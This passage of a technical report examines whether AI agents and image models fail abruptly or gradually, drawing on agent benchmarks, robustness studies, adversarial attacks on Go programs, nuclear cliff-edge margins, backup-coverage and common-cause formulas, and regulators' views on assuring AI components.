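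Two features of the design may make the cliff look sharper than it is. First, the researchers chose the object-moving world for their main tests partly because it had steep drops. In a pilot with ten runs per setting, it was the only candidate that met all their conditions, which included a drop of at least 20 percentage points between neighbouring settings in both of the models they tried. Second, the sizes double from one setting to the next, so a fall between 10 and 20 follows a large change in size. The pattern was less clean in the other two worlds. In the route-finding world, success declined as either measure rose, which gave a diagonal boundary, and in the tool-chain world, extra conditions reduced success even with only 5 things to track.

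In a finer scan, with the number of conditions fixed at one, Claude Haiku 4.5's threshold was about 14 things to track. The same procedure gave about 19 for GPT-4o-mini, 16 for GPT-4o and 10 for Llama 3 70B. Song and Cai conclude that stronger models have higher thresholds, but their figures don't fully support this, since GPT-4o-mini had a higher threshold than GPT-4o despite being smaller and cheaper.

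The most useful finding for planners is that, in failed runs near the boundary, the agent's record of the world usually stopped matching the true state before the agent first tried an impossible action. Song and Cai, who averaged the match over a short window, found that the record failed first in 71% to 78% of these runs, depending on the world and the model, with a median lead of two steps. In the object-moving world, the match between Claude Haiku 4.5's record and reality averaged 84% three steps before the first impossible action, 68% two steps before, 51% one step before, and 39% at the action itself.

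So most of these collapses had a short lead-up in which the agent's actions were still valid but its beliefs about the world were wrong. In 22% to 26% of the runs, its beliefs and actions failed at the same step, leaving no warning. The lead-up was visible only because the simulator held the true state. Outside a simulator, a monitor would need another way to learn that state.

### Long chains of steps

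Studies that vary the length of a task, rather than how much the model must track, mostly find slopes. In Mittal's study, the largest to fit a curve, with 10,664 runs, the compounding formula fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task.

Three of the four tasks gave the agent a stream of instructions. It had to keep account balances, follow a variable through a series of assignments, or apply a sequence of edits to a short text. Of these three, editing produced the steepest decline, because one wrong edit spoils everything after it. Following a variable produced the shallowest, at least among the strongest models. The declines were steepest of all in the fourth task, where the agent had to act for itself, following a hidden chain of links and inspecting each one to learn where the next led.

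| Share of chains completed | 2 links | 4 links | 8 links | 16 links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 93% | 67% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 73% | 7% | 13% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 100% | 47% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 7% | 13% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 20% | 53% | 0% | 0% |
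| Llama 3.2 1B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Seven of the nine models completed every two-link chain, but none completed more than a third of the 16-link chains. DeepSeek-V3's decline was close to a slope. It completed 67% of eight-link chains and 27% of 16-link chains. A constant error rate per link would predict 44% at 16 links, and the difference is within chance. GPT-4o-mini's decline was not close to a slope, because it completed every four-link chain but only 20% of eight-link chains. If that 20% came from a constant error rate, it would have completed about 45% of four-link chains, and the odds of its completing all of them would be a few in a million.

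Each percentage in the table is a multiple of one fifteenth, which suggests 15 runs per cell. With so few runs, an observed 87% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 62% to 96%. The small samples may also explain why Qwen2.5-7B appears to improve between four and 16 links. The curve fits are limited too, because each uses at most five task lengths and the best of three candidate curves may still fit poorly. The count of 28 in 36 is evidence that slopes are common, but there could still be a cliff between two of the lengths tested.

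Mittal also found that 21% of runs contained a turn that the surrounding software could not read as a valid action, and that this share rose with task length. These failures are not reasoning mistakes, and stricter software could catch them immediately. An evaluation that records only final success or failure does not distinguish them from errors that nobody would notice.

Khanal and colleagues used tasks closer to real work, such as fixing code, researching on the web and processing documents. They ran ten open models on 396 tasks, for 23,392 runs in all, and grouped the tasks by how long each would take a person. The table gives the share of runs that fully succeeded.

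| | Up to 5 minutes | 5–30 minutes | 30–120 minutes | Over 2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 93% | 93% | 85% | 80% |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 95% | 90% | 79% | 67% |
| Qwen3 30B | 76% | 48% | 22% | 34% |
| Mistral Nemo | 54% | 12% | 12% | 8% |
| Average of ten models | 76% | 60% | 51% | 52% |

The better models declined gently as tasks grew from minutes to hours. Mistral Nemo, a small model, lost most of its success at the first increase in task length and stayed low after that. Khanal and colleagues conclude that several models decline more steeply than compounding would predict. They predicted 33% success for Qwen3 30B on tasks of 30 to 120 minutes and observed 22%. For Mistral Nemo on tasks of 5 to 30 minutes, they predicted 29% and observed 12%.

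That conclusion depends on how many steps the longer tasks take, which the researchers had to assume. They treated the second group as twice as long as the first and the third as four times as long. But the time a task takes a person is a loose guide to the number of steps. By their count, a document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need four to eight actions from an agent, while a programming task of the same duration needs 15 to 25. The average also stops falling after the third group, whereas any compounding formula would predict a further fall if the tasks kept getting longer.

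The kind of work mattered more than the length of the task. On a score that gives partial credit for finished subtasks, programming fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, while document processing fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. An operator who tested agents on documents and then used them on code would see a much steeper decline than in the tests.

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) found something closer to cliffs. They ran GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet more than 3,100 times on web, operating-system, database and robot tasks, lengthening the tasks in stages. Success generally held steady or fell slowly at first, then dropped sharply until the agents failed almost every time in all four areas. The web agents collapsed after very few extensions and performance on the robot tasks fell steeply from the start, while the operating-system and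 database agents lasted longer. After the drop, the two models performed similarly in three of the four areas.

However, the stages in that study differ in size. For the database tasks, one extension might add two or three filtering operations. For the web and robot tasks, the researchers combined complete tasks into one, and a single purchase on a shopping site can take eight actions. If an agent completes one of these tasks 60% of the time, independently of the others, it completes two in a row 36% of the time and four in a row 13% of the time. A graph of success by stage would show an early collapse caused by compounding alone. Wang and colleagues describe the breaking point as a region of the curve, not a single value, and say that it varies with both the model and the kind of task.

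### Images, weather and Go

Studies of image models like the delivery robot's form a different line of research, and they usually show smooth declines. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) damaged a standard set of test photographs in 15 ways, including noise, blur, fog and frost, at five strengths each. Accuracy typically fell further with each increase in strength rather than collapsing at one of them.

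Benchmark curves of accuracy against fog average over thousands of unrelated photographs, which a model starts to get wrong at different strengths of fog. A robot in one foggy street takes hundreds of pictures that resemble each other, so the model is more likely to get them wrong together. A smooth benchmark curve therefore does not guarantee that accuracy will decline smoothly on the street.

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) compared many models on familiar data and on data from a changed source, and found that the two accuracies rose together along a nearly straight line. An engineer who knows the line can estimate how much accuracy a new model will lose on the changed source from its score on familiar data. Although this result is sometimes read as reassuring, it describes how different models perform under one fixed change, so it does not show whether one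 model's accuracy falls gradually or suddenly as the change grows. The relationship was also weaker for some artificially damaged images and for tissue samples from a different hospital.

Go provides the clearest case of a component that almost always performs superbly but fails in one kind of position. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent against KataGo, a program that plays better than any human. The opponent won more than 97% of games by steering KataGo into positions where it blundered badly, rather than by playing well. The attack also worked against other superhuman programs, and expert human players could learn it and win without a computer's help. KataGo remained vulnerable even after its developers trained it against the attack.

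Graphs of KataGo's strength against ordinary opponents would have given no hint of this failure. The researchers found it by searching for an input that made the program fail, not by gradually making the game harder. In fraud detection, military systems and other settings where an attacker might run a similar search, a gradual decline in ordinary tests is little assurance that a system won't fail suddenly.

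### The strongest models

METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, estimates the length of task each leading model can complete. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a smooth curve of the model's chance of success against that time. A model's 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%, and its 80% horizon is defined the same way.

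The gap between the two horizons measures how sharp the decline is. With duration on a logarithmic scale, the curve has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / t₅₀)ᵇ),

where t is the duration, t₅₀ is the 50% horizon and b is the steepness. Solving for 80% gives t₈₀ = t₅₀ × 0.25^(1/b). If a model's 50% horizon is eight hours and b = 1, its 80% horizon is only two hours, which is a long slope. If b = 10, its 80% horizon is about seven hours, which is close to a cliff.

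METR's 2025 results show a long slope. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 studies of agents, summarises them as near-certain success on tasks that take people under about four minutes and less than 10% success on tasks over about four hours, a decline spread over a sixtyfold increase in length. However, the fitted curve is smooth whatever the data look like, and it pools tasks of many types. A model that fails abruptly at one hour on database work and at six hours on web work would also produce a gentle curve.

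The newest models are hard to measure because there are too few long tasks. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current task set. METR (2026) enlarged that set to 228 tasks in January. Of these, 31 take a person eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of the 31 and used estimates for the rest. Even with the larger set, the upper limit of its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times the central figure. This leaves the location of the decline uncertain, and its shape even more so.

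### What moves the threshold

Changing the model moves the threshold, though not always in the expected direction. Reasoning models lasted longer than direct-answer models on Apple's puzzles, and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the three-pair River Crossing that most of the models in Apple's tests had failed. Random sampling can also move the threshold. DeepSeek-R1 collapsed at four blocks on the block-stacking puzzle with sampling turned off, but lasted until 30 with it on. An engineer who turns sampling off to make a component more predictable could therefore make it fail on much smaller problems.

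Outside checks can help a great deal. Albayaydh and colleagues cite a benchmark in which an agent plans a multi-day trip under many constraints. GPT-4 produced a fully valid plan 0.6% of the time, although it met individual constraints far more often. Stronger reasoning models reached about 10%, and adding separate programs to verify the plans raised the best result to about 65%. These programs catch invalid plans so the model can try again, but they don't make the model itself better at planning.

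The way a task is given to a model can raise or lower the threshold at which it fails. Code helped o4-mini, but two copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro working together on the Tower of Hanoi failed at half as many disks as one copy working alone. Albayaydh and colleagues report that web agents which succeed on 40% to 50% of short tasks can fall below 10% when the same tasks are embedded in a longer history, even if the relevant information is still available to them. Most of those agents lost track of their goal and got stuck in loops.

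In two cases the threshold seems to disappear. A model that can write and run code needs only a short program for the Tower of Hanoi, and the program is the same length for five disks as for 15. In River Crossing with four seats, Gemini 2.5 Pro had no trouble at any size up to 100 pairs. In both puzzles, one simple rule covers every size, so larger versions are no harder. Where each added item makes the task harder, the experiments have only moved the threshold. Song and Cai found a threshold for every model they scanned, and replacing GPT-4o-mini with the larger GPT-4o would have lowered it from about 19 items to track to about 16.

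## What does reliability engineering teach about abrupt failure?

Some AI components fail suddenly and others decline slowly, so designers often have to plan without knowing which will happen. Engineers who build reactors, rockets and broadcasting networks have long faced a similar problem. Some of their methods keep a system a safe distance from a limit whose exact location is unknown. Others calculate how much a backup helps once the main unit has failed.

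### Margins around a cliff edge

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets nuclear safety standards, defines a *cliff edge effect* as severely abnormal plant behaviour that follows an abrupt transition after a small deviation in a plant parameter. A parameter can be a physical quantity, the condition of a piece of equipment or the size of a natural hazard. The IAEA expects cliff edges mostly where one parameter affects many parts at once, as flood height does. Water that stops just short of the rooms holding the emergency generators does little damage, but slightly higher water can disable all the generators.

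The IAEA's design standard requires that a small deviation in a parameter not lead to a cliff edge effect, and that the safety analysis show adequate margins. A margin is the distance between the conditions the designers assumed and those in which the plant would fail. Designers create this margin by assuming unfavourable starting conditions, poor equipment performance and the single failure that would do most harm.

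In 2011 a tsunami overwhelmed the defences of the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan and flooded its emergency power supplies. The IAEA then strengthened its rules to require that the equipment forming the last protection against a large radioactive release have a margin against natural hazards worse than those the designers planned for at the site. A new paragraph in the revision of the IAEA's *Safety Assessment for Facilities and Activities*, drafted in 2014, requires assessors to confirm, where practicable, that there are adequate margins to avoid cliff edge effects with unacceptable consequences.

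An assessor can sometimes show that the point of abrupt failure lies beyond the safety margin without finding exactly where it is. Countries with low to medium seismic activity typically check that a reactor core would escape damage in an earthquake about 50% stronger than the design earthquake. A similar check for the delivery robot, whose operating envelope ends at 10 lux, would divide that limit by 1.5 and test the image model down to about 6.7 lux. The model collapses between 5 and 4 lux, so it would pass, though the test would not locate the threshold. If the threshold had been 7 lux, the test would have caught it, and the team would have raised the limit.

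The idea is still in use. In the United States, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Summary Report* (2025) describes a draft list of priorities for reviewing a new type of reactor, and identifying cliff-edge behaviours is among the highest.

### Failures that give warning

An analogue television picture grew grainier as the signal weakened, and people at the edge of a transmitter's range could watch a poor picture for years. A digital picture stays clear as the signal weakens, then breaks into blocks, freezes or disappears.

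Digital television reception fails abruptly because of error correction. The broadcaster adds spare data to the signal, which the receiver uses to repair errors up to a limit. One common code sends blocks of 204 bytes and can repair up to eight wrong bytes in each. If 1% of bytes arrive wrong, independently of each other, an average block contains two errors and only about one block in 4,000 contains more than eight. If 5% arrive wrong, the average is ten errors, and about 70% of blocks contain too many to repair.

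The spare data remove the small faults that would have warned the viewer, much as a panel of 101 voters hides the decline of its members. However, the receiver can count the bytes it repairs, and the count rises well before the picture breaks up. Builders of AI-enabled systems that rely on votes or retries can log split votes and repeated attempts to get a similar early warning. Broadcasters can also make the failure less abrupt by sending a second, sturdier stream at lower quality. Some digital radio stations send an analogue copy of the programme, which the receiver switches to when it loses the digital signal.

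Structural engineers prefer materials and designs that fail gradually. Mild steel stretches a long way before it breaks, whereas glass snaps. A reinforced concrete beam can fail either way, depending on how much steel it contains. With a moderate amount, the steel stretches first, and the beam sags and cracks visibly while still carrying its load. With too much, the beam is stronger, but the concrete crushes first, with little warning. Engineers therefore limit the steel and accept a weaker beam.

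The robot's designers could make the same trade-off. Suppose one image model finds 98% of pedestrians in daylight but fails suddenly as the light fades, while another finds 96% in daylight and misses a few more with each drop in light. The designers might choose the second model because a monitor could detect its gradual decline.

### Wear, chance and design faults

Reliability theory distinguishes failures by whether anything measurable precedes them. A *soft failure* is the end of a gradual process. If a robot's brake pads start 10 millimetres thick, lose one millimetre a month and must not fall below three, a mechanic can prevent failure by replacing them every six months.

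A *hard failure* is sudden. The simplest model gives it a constant rate λ, so the probability of surviving for a time t is e^(−λt). Under this model, a circuit board that has worked for a year is as likely to fail tomorrow as a new one, so inspecting it or replacing it early does not make failure less likely. Designers can only make the failure harmless or detect it quickly. The IAEA standard on safety assessment has assessors check whether the designers preferred a fail-safe design and, if that was impracticable, whether they provided an effective way of detecting failures. Brakes that springs apply when power is lost are fail-safe, but an image model that returns an empty list when it gets no usable image is not, because an empty list also means that the model found no objects.

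Engineers separate random hardware failures from systematic faults, which are design mistakes that every copy shares. A spare lamp helps because two identical lamps burn out at different times, but a spare copy of a program has the same mistakes as the original and fails on the same inputs.

The first flight of the European rocket Ariane 5, in June 1996, is the standard example of abrupt failure. Two identical units with identical software measured the rocket's movement, one active and one on standby. About 37 seconds into the flight sequence, a value related to horizontal velocity exceeded a limit in the standby unit's software, and that unit stopped working. The active unit failed for the same reason about 0.05 seconds later, according to extracts from the inquiry report hosted by Universität Bielefeld. The main computer could not switch to the standby unit because it had already failed.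 The rocket veered off course and broke up at about 3,700 metres, according to ESA's *Ariane 501 Presentation of Inquiry Board report* (1996).

Engineers had written that software for Ariane 4, which gained horizontal speed more slowly. The units failed because the new rocket took them outside the range their designers had assumed, as dusk does with the robot's image model. ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* includes a recommendation to reconsider which components count as critical, taking software failures into account.

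### What a backup is worth

A backup is useful only if the system notices that the main unit has failed and switches over. *Coverage*, c, is the probability that both happen. If the main unit works with probability R₁ and the backup with probability R₂, and the two fail independently, the system works in either of two cases. The main unit works, which has probability R₁, or it fails, the switch succeeds and the backup works, which has probability (1 − R₁) × c × R₂. Adding them gives

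R = R₁ + (1 − R₁) × c × R₂.

Suppose the main unit fails once in 100 uses and the backup once in 1,000. With perfect coverage,

R = 0.99 + 0.01 × 1 × 0.999 = 0.99999,

so the system fails once in 100,000 uses. If c = 0.9, then R = 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.999 ≈ 0.99899, and the system fails about once in 1,000 uses. One missed switch in ten makes the system about a hundred times less reliable.

The table gives system failures per million uses when the main unit fails once in 100.

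| Coverage | Backup fails 1 in 100 | Backup fails 1 in 1,000 | Backup never fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 10 | 0 |
| 99% | 199 | 110 | 100 |
| 90% | 1,090 | 1,009 | 1,000 |
| 50% | 5,050 | 5,005 | 5,000 |

At 90% coverage, replacing a mediocre backup with a perfect one prevents only 90 of 1,090 failures. Raising coverage to 99% and keeping the mediocre backup prevents about 890. A team that can't reliably detect its first model's failures would therefore gain more from improving detection than from buying a better second model.

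Coverage (c) is the weak point of many AI-enabled systems because their components can fail silently. When a component crashes, c is close to 1, but when an image model returns empty lists in the dark, c depends entirely on a light meter or some other monitor.

### When extra copies hurt

The formula above assumes that an idle backup can do no harm. That assumption no longer holds when several units run at once and the system acts on the output of any unit that appears healthy.

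Suppose the robot carries n image models, each with its own health check. A model fails with probability p. Its check catches the failure with probability c, and the software then ignores that model. If the check misses the failure, the software acts on the bad output and the robot is in danger, however well the other models are doing. Each model is then in one of three states:

- working, with probability 1 − p
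- failed and caught, with probability pc
- failed and missed, with probability p(1 − c)

The robot is safe if no model has failed and been missed and at least one is working. The probability that no failure goes unnoticed is (1 − p(1 − c))ⁿ. This includes the case in which all n models have failed and been caught, which has probability (pc)ⁿ and leaves the robot with no model at all. Subtracting it gives

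R = (1 − p(1 − c))ⁿ − (pc)ⁿ.

With p = 0.01 and c = 0.99, the results are as follows.

| Models | System failures per million uses |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 298 |
| 3 | 301 |
| 4 | 400 |
| 10 | 1,000 |

The system is safest with two models. A third almost removes the chance of running out of working models, but it raises the chance of an unnoticed failure by 100 in a million. A system with ten models is more than three times as likely to fail as a system with two.

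The best number of models depends on how reliable each one is. If each model fails once in ten uses instead of once in 100, the best number rises to three, because running out of working models is then a larger risk. *Reliability of systems subjected to imperfect fault coverage*, a review by Levitin, Ng and colleagues (2013), states the general rule that when coverage is imperfect, adding redundancy can't raise reliability without limit. For units that are already fairly reliable, *Achievable Limits on the Reliability of k-out-of-n:G Systems* (2008) gives the best number as two when each unit has its own coverage, and four when the system chooses among units mainly by voting.

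### Failures with a common cause

Both formulas assume that units fail independently, so they do not hold for common-cause failures, in which one cause disables several units. According to *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020), backup systems in the North American blackout of 2003 failed in the same way as the primary systems because the two were too similar.

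When software components fail together, it is usually because a trigger, such as an unexpected input, exposes a defect they share. For example, two image models trained on similar photographs, none taken at night, could both fail at nightfall. *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software* (2019), a literature review, found no method that could identify common-cause failures in neural networks or defend against them.

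The *beta-factor model* is the simplest way to include this in a calculation. It assumes that a fraction β of each unit's failures come from causes that disable every unit, and that the rest are independent. If each of two units fails with probability p, then

P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)².

Suppose each of the robot's two image models misses a pedestrian in one picture out of 100. If the models were independent, both would miss the same pedestrian once in 10,000 pictures. If 40% of the misses come from gaps that the two training sets share, such as people in dark rain capes, both miss the pedestrian in

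0.4 × 0.01 + (0.6 × 0.01)² ≈ 0.004

of pictures, or one in 250. The second model has made the robot two and a half times better, not a hundred times better. Adding a third model with the same gaps hardly helps, as the table shows.

| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Both of two models fail, per million | All three models fail, per million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 |
| 10% | 1,081 | 1,001 |
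| 40% | 4,036 | 4,000 |
| 100% | 10,000 | 10,000 |

### How correlated are model errors?

Researchers who measure shared errors usually report a correlation, which is easy to convert to an approximate β. If two models each fail with probability p and the correlation between their failures is φ, the probability that both fail is p² + φp(1 − p). For rare failures this is close to φp, so φ is roughly equivalent to β.

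*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine language models as judges on about 1,000 items. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, so by the earlier formula for effective votes, the nine judges were worth 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The task was hard enough that two to four independent judges would have erred on a typical item, so these results may not hold for components that seldom fail. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were worth 3.51 independent ones, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.2. Changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors.

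*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. It suggests overlapping training data as one reason. These correlations need careful interpretation, though. When an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction, so even excellent forecasters' errors would be highly correlated.

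*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined answers from more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen at random. This figure doesn't measure how often both models are wrong, but it matters for coverage because many designs detect failures by comparing two units and stopping when they disagree. Two models that give the same wrong answer pass that test. Shared errors can therefore disable both the backup and failure detection at the same time.

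In 1986 Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers write the same missile-defence program separately, and found that the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They used 23 models and three programming languages to produce 48 programs that passed an entry test, then ran each on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, whereas 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. One recurring mistake was to calculate the circle through three points when the specification asked for the smallest circle containing them.

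Voting still helped. Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three programs, and the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. About 68% of the groups never failed, while the others failed on an average of 416 inputs, close to the maximum of 419 for any group. Voting suppressed the mistakes that only one program made, including those of a program that failed on 10,469 inputs, but had almost no effect on the shared mistake.

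In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result on 224 programming problems with twelve models. Majority voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, which is 44% of the gain that independent failures would have given. When all five programs came from the same model, voting achieved only 24% of the gain expected from independent failures. Asking the model to think step by step or to be unconventional made almost no difference.

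Failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input. The researchers' overlap score rose from 2.04 on ordinary tests to 3.39 on edge cases. Part of that rise is due to the number of tests, because the score grows with its square root and there were about twice as many edge-case tests. The same strength of overlap would have given a score of about 2.9. The remaining difference is modest, but it suggests that a second model is a slightly weaker backup near the limit of the first.

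The evidence is mixed on whether better models will help. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models failed on more distinctive sets of tests. The first study measured which wrong answers models chose, while the second measured which tests programs failed. Neither answers the question for image models or controllers.

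Careful selection of models can reduce the overlap in their errors. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) took free-form answers from 38 models and measured how well a compression program could shrink two models' answers together, since answers that share patterns compress better as a pair. They then counted shared wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks. After correction for chance, the overlap averaged 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the least similar, so even the least similar pairs shared more errors than chance would explain. Comparing the answers' meanings did not identify the pairs with less overlap.

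Using different types of sensor is another kind of diversity. If one of the robot's detectors uses a camera and the other uses ultrasound, darkness affects only the camera. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) recommends sensors that work on different principles. It warns, however, that when the problem is a shortfall in performance rather than a hardware or software fault, this can reduce common causes but not eliminate them. Heavy snow, for example, can trouble both detectors.

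*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) calculates that, in the best case, treating two driving networks as independent would cut the test data needed for a given level of confidence from 1.5 trillion video frames to about 52 million. This makes independence a tempting assumption, but the saving shrinks as the networks' errors become more correlated.

### The time budget

A fallback helps only if the system can detect the failure, switch over and let the fallback act before the hazard develops. Ariane's second unit failed 0.05 seconds after the first, which would have left almost no time for any response, even one that did not depend on the failed backup.

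Suppose the robot is travelling at 1.5 metres per second towards a person four metres away when its image model collapses. If the brakes slow it by 1.5 metres per second every second, it needs v²/2a = 0.75 metres to stop. It covers the other 3.25 metres in about 2.2 seconds, so braking must start within that time. A light meter that responds in half a second is fast enough. A rule that waits for ten empty lists in a row, at two lists a second, takes five seconds, and the robot reaches the person before then.

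Coverage therefore depends on speed as well as on the monitor. Suppose the time to detect a failure averages one second and follows the same exponential curve as a constant failure rate, and switching takes another 0.2 seconds. At 1.5 metres per second, the system detects the failure in time in 1 − e^(−1.97) ≈ 86% of cases. At half a metre per second, the robot needs only eight centimetres to stop and has 7.8 seconds to detect the failure and switch, which raises the figure to about 99.95% with the same model and monitor.

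Even a short warning can be enough if the fallback is quick. The IAEA notes that even a very late warning of an external hazard is valuable, because a reactor can be shut down very quickly. Removing the decay heat from its fuel takes far longer, so a fast shutdown removes only part of the danger. Stopping the robot halfway over a road crossing also removes only part of the danger, so its time budget must include leaving the crossing.

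### Backups that nobody has tested

The formula for a backup's worth includes R₂, the probability that the backup works when the system needs it. When a main unit's hardware fails, the unit usually stops, so people notice. But an idle backup can fail in March without anyone noticing until they need it in November.

If an idle unit fails at a constant rate λ and engineers test it every T days, the probability that it is broken t days after a test is 1 − e^(−λt), or about λt when λt is small. This rises from zero just after a test to λT just before the next one, so the average is

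average unavailability ≈ λT / 2.

Suppose the robot's ultrasonic fallback fails about once in 1,000 days, so λ = 0.001 per day. With the same hardware, the fallback is broken 0.001 × 30 / 2 = 1.5% of the time if it is tested monthly and 0.05% of the time if it is tested daily. If it is tested yearly, the approximation gives 18%, and the exact average is about 16%.

Software does not wear out, but it can break while idle because people change the software around it. If a company releases an update every week, and one update in 100 accidentally disables the fallback, then the fallback's failure rate λ is 0.01 per week. If the company tests the fallback every 13 weeks, it will be broken about 6.5% of the time. The test has to cover the whole path, from the monitor's signal through the switch to the stopped robot, because a test of the ultrasonic sensors alone would not reveal a broken switch.

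### Where the parallels stop

These methods transfer best when they deal with what happens after a failure. Detection, switching, time limits and tests of the backup matter in the same way whatever caused the main unit to fail. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), a study of the main safety standard for car electronics, argues that a trained model fails like any other software, by giving an incorrect output for some input, and that the standard's existing recommendations for failure analysis therefore apply. This is a fair account of the consequences of a failure, but it is much less helpful for predicting when one will happen.

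Reliability formulas need a failure probability, and an AI component does not have a fixed one. Manufacturers can estimate a relay's failure probability by running thousands of identical relays and counting the failures. An image model's error rate depends on the pictures it receives, so a rate measured over a whole year is wrong for a robot in December, when it spends more time in the dark. Putting p = 0.01 into an equation treats a rate that depends on the test conditions as if it were a property of the model.

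The edge is also harder to avoid. A reactor's designers can list most of the important parameters, such as temperature, pressure and water level, and keep a margin on each. A camera picture contains millions of numbers, and the threshold depends on combinations of them that nobody has named. Even if only ten conditions mattered, such as light, rain and glare, and each had ten levels, testing all ten billion combinations at one per second would take more than 300 years. A generous margin on light does not protect a robot from a low sun on wet paving. Notes by two advisers, attached to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' report but not its official position, give the example of a robot that had learned to avoid a radioactive spill but could no longer do so after testers moved the spill slightly.

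Finally, an AI component's failures are not random in the sense that the formulas require. In *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021), specialists from the aviation, rail and car industries point out that the learning process involves chance and that the trained model's behavior depends mostly on data, not written instructions. A trained image model usually gives the same answer to the same picture. Its failures cluster in particular conditions and occur together across a whole fleet, and an attacker may search for inputs that cause them.

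The coverage formula can still describe a collapse if the designer stops treating the main unit's failure as rare. The planning rule sets R₁ to zero outside the operating envelope, so the formula becomes R = c × R₂. With the earlier values of c = 0.9 and R₂ = 0.999, the system then works only about 90% of the time. Ninety per cent coverage might be tolerable for a part that fails once in 100 uses, but a robot that is out every evening would meet darkness each time and fail to switch to its backup about three times a month.

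## How can an assessor accept a component whose failure rate is unknown?

An assessor can accept a component with an unknown failure rate if the system around it stays safe whatever the component does. Otherwise, the assessor must decide how much to trust the component based on limited evidence. Engineers set out this reasoning in a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

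### Why there is no number

In September 2024 the nuclear regulators of Canada (CNSC), Britain (ONR) and the United States (NRC) said that no method existed to quantify the failure probability of an AI component within a system. They added that this made it difficult to trust such a component to perform a function "with any level of integrity". Their paper offers principles for developers and operators but is not formal guidance or a requirement.

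The regulators' later publications don't suggest that they have found a method. Britain's regulator, ONR, had taken the same view in 2023, when it ran a "regulatory sandbox" with the Environment Agency in which regulators and companies worked through two possible uses of AI. The participants thought that attaching reliability figures to an AI system could encourage the wrong behaviour. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026), which covers a second trial, notes that researchers still have no suitable way to assure safety where an AI failure would have serious consequences. It also reports signs that a suitable architecture may be enough to demonstrate safety in some applications. ONR has therefore become more optimistic about systems that contain AI, but not about the AI components themselves. It does not present the report as a formal regulatory position.

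In the United States, NRC staff were still deciding what kind of guidance to write in September 2025. *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* (Dennis, 2025) listed new regulations and reliance on existing AI standards among the staff's least preferred options. In Canada, CNSC ranked 30 new technologies and identified generative AI as a high priority with low regulatory readiness.

Aviation engineers have tried to work with a number. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* defines a model's failure probability as the share of wrong answers it would give over an endless run of inputs, with each input x turning up as often as it does in use:

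P(failure) = Σ Pr(x), summed over every input x that the model gets wrong.

The paper's example is a camera system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a no-entry sign. Pilots also look for the signs, so losing the warning counts as a minor failure, and the sign detector's failure probability can be at most 0.0002. The detector examines 12 images and confirms a sign if enough of them show it.

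Suppose that detecting the sign in six of the 12 images is enough to confirm it, and that the detector misses the sign in 12% of images, independently of each other. The probability that it fails to confirm the sign is then about 0.00016, which meets the target. But images taken seconds apart share the same light and weather. If one sign in 1,000 stands in fog so thick that the detector misses it in all 12 images, the failure probability is at least 0.001, five times the target. The definition is sound, but engineers can use it only if they know how often each condition occurs, and they know least about the rare conditions that cause failures.

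Conventional aircraft software has no failure probability either. Aviation authorities rely instead on a rigorous development process for confidence that the engineers have found and corrected the mistakes. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, explain that this alternative isn't available for AI because it depends on a near-complete understanding of how the system works, which nobody has for a trained model. Testing cannot provide the missing confidence when the target is less than one failure in a billion demands.

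### Trusting the architecture

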